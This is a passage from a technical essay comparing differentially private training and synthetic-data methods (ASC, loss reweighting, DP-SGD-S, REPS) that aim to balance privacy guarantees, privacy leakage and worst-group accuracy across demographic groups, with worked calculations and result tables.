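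The privacy proof compares two datasets that differ in one record of one group. The other groups add the same amount to the gradient sum in both cases. The affected group's sum can change by at most twice its clipping bound, and step 3 sets that bound so that the change stays within the budget. The same limit therefore applies at every training step, whichever group contains the record. Because the weights depend only on noisy losses, the privacy losses of all the training steps add up.

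The proof covers replacing a record only with another from the same group, so it assumes group sizes are public and doesn't protect group labels. Equal guarantees would make this easier to fix. If the developer drew records independently, at rates that didn't depend on the exact group sizes, the μ value for hiding whether someone belongs to A or B would be the sum of the two groups' μ values. With μ = 0.32 for each group, ε would be about 2.6, whereas it was 8.7 with balanced batches and a shared clipping bound.

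### The limit set by group size

Group B's 256 records can now move the gradient sum by at most 256 × 0.21C, or about 54C. Under uniform sampling, its 51 records, each with a bound of C, could move the sum by at most 51C. So B has five times as many records in the batch, but together they can move the sum only about 6% further.

This is close to a general rule. Räisä, Jälkö and Honkela (2024), in *Subsampling is not Magic*, prove that for a fixed (ε, δ), the noise that training needs becomes proportional to the sampling rate as the number of steps grows. Equivalently, if the noise is fixed, doubling a group's sampling rate means halving its clipping bound. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues apply this to groups. A group with n_g records and sampling rate q_g has q_g·n_g records in an average batch, and each can contribute at most K/q_g, where K is the bound that would apply if every record took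 part in every step. The product is

q_g·n_g · K/q_g = n_g·K,

and the sampling rate drops out. Under equal guarantees, a group's maximum contribution to a step is proportional to its size. The 6% gain in the example exists because 5,000 steps at this noise level aren't quite at the limit. Sampling B even more often could raise it to about 7%, and no further.

The rule severely limits how much the model can learn from very small groups. Under uniform sampling with σ = 2, even if the gradients of all 10 people in a group had length C and pointed the same way at every step, their combined contribution over 5,000 steps would be only about three times the standard deviation of the accumulated noise in that direction.

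More records do raise the limit. If the developer doubled the number of people in group B and kept the sampling rate and noise the same, B's maximum contribution would double and nobody's guarantee would weaken. Zhou and Bassily give a sense of how much this helps. They study convex losses and groups of equal size n, and measure how far the worst group's loss on new data is from the best achievable. Ignoring constants and logarithms, their algorithm brings this gap down to

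1/√n + √d/(n·ε),

where d is the number of model parameters, and with a fixed dataset for each group no private method can do much better. The first term would be there without privacy. The second is the price of privacy, and it falls faster as the group grows: doubling n halves it, but cuts the first term by only about 30%.

One reason to sample a small group more often is that the limit applies to the maximum contribution, and many gradients are shorter than their bound. If every gradient in both groups had length 0.2C, uniform sampling would let A contribute up to 92C and B up to 10C. With ASC's equal quotas, each could contribute up to 51C. ASC therefore rebalances the groups' contributions fully when gradients are short, but has almost no effect when they are long.

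The other reason is that a larger sample is more reliable. Räisä and colleagues split the randomness of a DP-SGD update into two parts, one from the choice of records in the batch and one from the privacy noise. In the limit of many steps, a higher sampling rate shrinks the first part and leaves the second unchanged relative to the signal.

### Two simpler methods

Cairney-Leeming and colleagues compare ASC with two methods that also give every group the same privacy guarantee. Both adjust the group weights as ASC does.

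The first method, loss reweighting, draws a uniform batch and multiplies each example's gradient by λ_g·N/n_g, where λ_g is the group's current weight. At equal weights, this factor is 5 for group B. The method then clips each scaled gradient to one shared bound, so the model updates keep the guarantee of ordinary DP-SGD.

The second is a variant of Zhou and Bassily's algorithm, which draws each batch from a single group. It makes the batch size proportional to the size of the chosen group. Every record then has the same chance of selection once its group is chosen, and the guarantee again matches that of DP-SGD, but small groups get tiny batches. On CelebA, a nominal batch of 256 shrinks to about two images when the algorithm picks blond men, the smallest group. The noise multiplier is only 5.59, compared with 570 for the original algorithm, but the variant divides the noisy sum by two instead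 of 256. The noise in an update for blond men is therefore about as large as in the original, and the variant mainly helps by making updates for the larger groups much less noisy.

The three methods differ most in sampling variance, which is how much an update varies with the choice of records. The table applies their formulas to the two-group example with equal weights, leaving out a small correction for sampling without replacement. V is the variance of a record's gradient within its group, which I assume is the same for both groups.

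| | Variance within groups | Variance from differences between groups |
|---|---|---|
| ASC | V/512 | None |
| Loss reweighting | 2.8V/512 | Shrinks as batches grow |
| Proportional batches | 5.6V/512 | Stays the same however large the batch |

ASC avoids the second kind of variance because each batch contains a fixed share of every group. With proportional batches, each update follows one group's gradient, so updates move the model in different directions from step to step. On an unbalanced version of MNIST, ASC's estimated sampling variance was about one hundredth that of either one-group-per-batch method.

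In the limit where clipping bounds are inversely proportional to sampling rates, ASC and loss reweighting produce the same update on average. ASC takes 256 gradients from group B and clips them to C/5, while loss reweighting takes 51, multiplies them by 5 and clips them to C. Multiplying a gradient by 5 and then clipping it to C gives the same vector as clipping it to C/5 and then multiplying by 5, so the two methods differ only in sampling variance.

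### Worst-group accuracy at ε = 1

Cairney-Leeming and colleagues tested the methods on three datasets. In the unbalanced MNIST, each digit is a group, and the training data has only 474 images of the digit 8. The CelebA task is to predict whether a photograph shows a man or a woman, and the groups combine this label with hair colour. The third dataset contains bank account applications, grouped by whether the application is fraudulent and whether the applicant is over 50. The table shows worst-group accuracy at ε = 1, with the average across groups in brackets.

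| | Unbalanced MNIST | CelebA | Bank fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASC | 75.2% (86.3%) | 64.4% (75.9%) | 46.3% (57.8%) |
| Loss reweighting | 62.8% (74.7%) | 28.3% (72.5%) | 44.9% (56.2%) |
| Proportional batches | 7.5% (22.0%) | 34.0% (64.2%) | 35.7% (54.3%) |
| DP-SGD | 20.4% (84.8%) | 16.7% (67.8%) | 0.9% (50.0%) |

ASC had the best worst-group accuracy on all three datasets without sacrificing average accuracy. Its privacy overhead is also small. On CelebA, accounting for the noisy losses raised the noise multiplier from 5.08 to 5.59. On unbalanced MNIST, ASC stayed first and loss reweighting second as ε varied from 0.1 to 5.

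The bank fraud result is weak evidence for ASC. Its lead over loss reweighting is 1.4 percentage points, less than the standard deviation between runs. ASC's accuracy on its worst group is also below the roughly 50% that random guessing would achieve for any group, since the task has only two possible answers.

Sampling variance is unlikely to explain ASC's 36-point lead over loss reweighting on CelebA. The variance formulas leave out clipping. A uniform batch of 256 contains about two blond men, and with clipping, chance variation in their contribution has a standard deviation of at most about 1.5C in any direction, compared with about 5.6C for the privacy noise. Reducing the sampling variation therefore shouldn't matter much. The lead may come from the training settings, which were tuned separately for each method, or from ASC's actual clipping bounds, which needn't follow the inverse rule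 exactly. Running both methods with identical settings and fixed weights would help identify the cause.

The privacy loss from tuning on validation data was not counted. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues accept this for comparing methods but say it would be unacceptable in a real application.

### Equal guarantees, unequal losses

ASC keeps the guarantees equal, but it only partly addresses Yu and colleagues' warning, because realised privacy losses can still differ below the shared limit.

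Suppose a record in group A and a record in group B both have a gradient of length 0.5C. Under uniform sampling, they lose the same amount of privacy. With ASC's equal quotas, the gradient of the record in B exceeds its bound of 0.21C, so the record loses as much privacy as the guarantee allows, 0.000021 per step at order 2. The gradient of the record in A is well below its bound of 1.6C, and the record enters fewer batches than before, so its loss is about 0.0000014. The record in B therefore loses 14 times as much privacy, although both have the same guarantee. Loss reweighting gives almost the same ratio.

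This is the mildest form of the conflict between equal accuracy and equal privacy. The extra attention to group B reduces protection that its members had in practice but were never guaranteed. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues didn't attack their models, so whether an attacker could exploit the difference is an open question.

### Clipping the most exposed groups harder

*On the Fairness of Privacy Protection* starts from measured leakage instead. Its algorithm, DP-SGD-S, tries to reduce the influence of the groups that contribute most to the gradient, since these were the easiest to attack. At each step it does the following:

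1. Shorten every gradient in the batch to a length of at most 1.
2. Add up the gradients of the whole batch, add noise, divide by the batch size and take the length of the result.
3. Do the same for each group, but divide by the group's size in the training data.
4. Set each group's clipping bound to C times the ratio of the batch's length to the group's length, with the ratio capped at 2.
5. Clip the original gradients to these bounds, and scale the noise to the largest of them.

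A group with a large contribution should get a small ratio and a tight bound. The noise in steps 2 and 3 is about ten times the usual level, which keeps the privacy loss from these estimates low.

The table compares DP-SGD-S with DP-SGD at ε = 10, with the disparity in attack risk again in percentage points.

| | Disparity, DP-SGD | Disparity, DP-SGD-S | Accuracy, DP-SGD | Accuracy, DP-SGD-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
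| MNIST | 3.54 | 2.92 | 94.5% | 92.6% |
| UTKFace | 1.19 | 0.74 | 86.8% | 84.6% |
| Law | 0.59 | 0.43 | 89.7% | 89.6% |
| Adult | 0.27 | 0.16 | 84.9% | 84.9% |

The disparity fell by between 18% and 41%, while accuracy dropped by about two percentage points on the image datasets and hardly at all on the others. At ε = 1, the disparity fell on every dataset except UTKFace, where it rose from 0.24 to 0.27, which is within the margin of error. UTKFace at ε = 1 was also the only one of 16 settings in which DP-SGD-S increased any group's risk.

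It's less clear that the group-specific bounds produced these gains. The MNIST training set has 800 images of each digit, and an average batch contains about 26 of each. As printed, the algorithm divides the sum of those 26 gradients by 800. If a digit's average gradient is as long as the batch's, this makes the digit's contribution look about 31 times smaller than the batch's, and the cap of 2 applies. If noise dominates both estimates, the ratio is still about 3, which also exceeds the cap. The algorithm would therefore give most or all digits the same doubled bound at most steps, which would amount to ordinary DP-SGD with a clipping bound of 2C and twice as much noise.

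The results fit this reading. More noise would lower accuracy and make every group harder to attack, which also narrows the gaps between them. On MNIST, DP-SGD had a disparity of 1.83 and an accuracy of 89.1% at ε = 1. Linear interpolation between DP-SGD's results at the two privacy levels gives a disparity of 2.94 at DP-SGD-S's accuracy, compared with the 2.92 that DP-SGD-S achieved. On UTKFace, the same calculation gives 0.78, compared with 0.74. The comparison is rough because the training settings also differed between the two privacy levels, and the code may calculate the ratio differently from the printed algorithm. Testing DP-SGD with a doubled clipping bound would show whether this reading is correct.

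Even if the bounds equalise measured leakage as intended, they don't equalise the guarantees. As with DPSGD-F, the developer can promise everyone only the ε that goes with the largest bound, and the measured disparity depends on the attack used. ASC, by contrast, gives every group the same guarantee against any attack, but an audit may still find more leakage for some groups than for others.

DP-SGD-S uses each record's group label and the exact group sizes. Removing one image of a digit changes that digit's divisor from 800 to 799. Unless the cap applies, this slightly changes the bound for all the other images of the digit. The resulting effect on the gradient sum is only about 3% of the bound, but the privacy accounting doesn't include it. The sizes therefore have to be public, or the developer has to add noise to them.

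### Giving exposed records less weight

*Risk-Equalized Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2026) protects vulnerable people by learning less from them. The method, REPS, generates artificial records from a private dataset in three stages:

1. Spend a tenth of the privacy budget on noisy histograms of every feature, and use them to score how rare each record's values are.
2. Give the rarest 10% of records weights below 1, which fall as the score rises.
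3. Clip each record's contribution to a set of summary statistics, multiply it by the weight, add noise to the total, and generate artificial records from the result.

The noise is the same as if all the weights were 1, so a record's privacy loss from the summary statistics is proportional to its weight. If the total ε is 1, with 0.1 used for scoring and 0.9 for the summary statistics, a record with a weight of 0.2 has a privacy loss of at most 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.28.

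Like other individual figures, this bound depends on the private record itself, so the developer couldn't promise it to the person in advance.

In tests on 6,000 simulated records, including 120 planted outliers, REPS reduced the attack advantage on the most unusual tenth of records from 76.0 to 72.8 percentage points at ε = 4. Assigning the same weights at random helped less, so it mattered which records had low weights. On real data, the gains were modest for a breast cancer dataset and inconsistent for Adult and a German credit dataset. One likely reason is that REPS scores records one feature at a time, while an attack can exploit unusual combinations of features.

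REPS assumes that the total number of records is public, but it needs no group labels or sizes because it finds exposed records by their rarity. For the same reason, it can unintentionally reduce a minority's influence. In DP-SGD with uniform sampling, giving every record in group B a weight of 0.2 after clipping would cut the group's maximum contribution from 51C to 10C. The developers of REPS recognise this risk and recommend treating the strength of the weighting as a policy choice and reporting how well the artificial data serves each subgroup.
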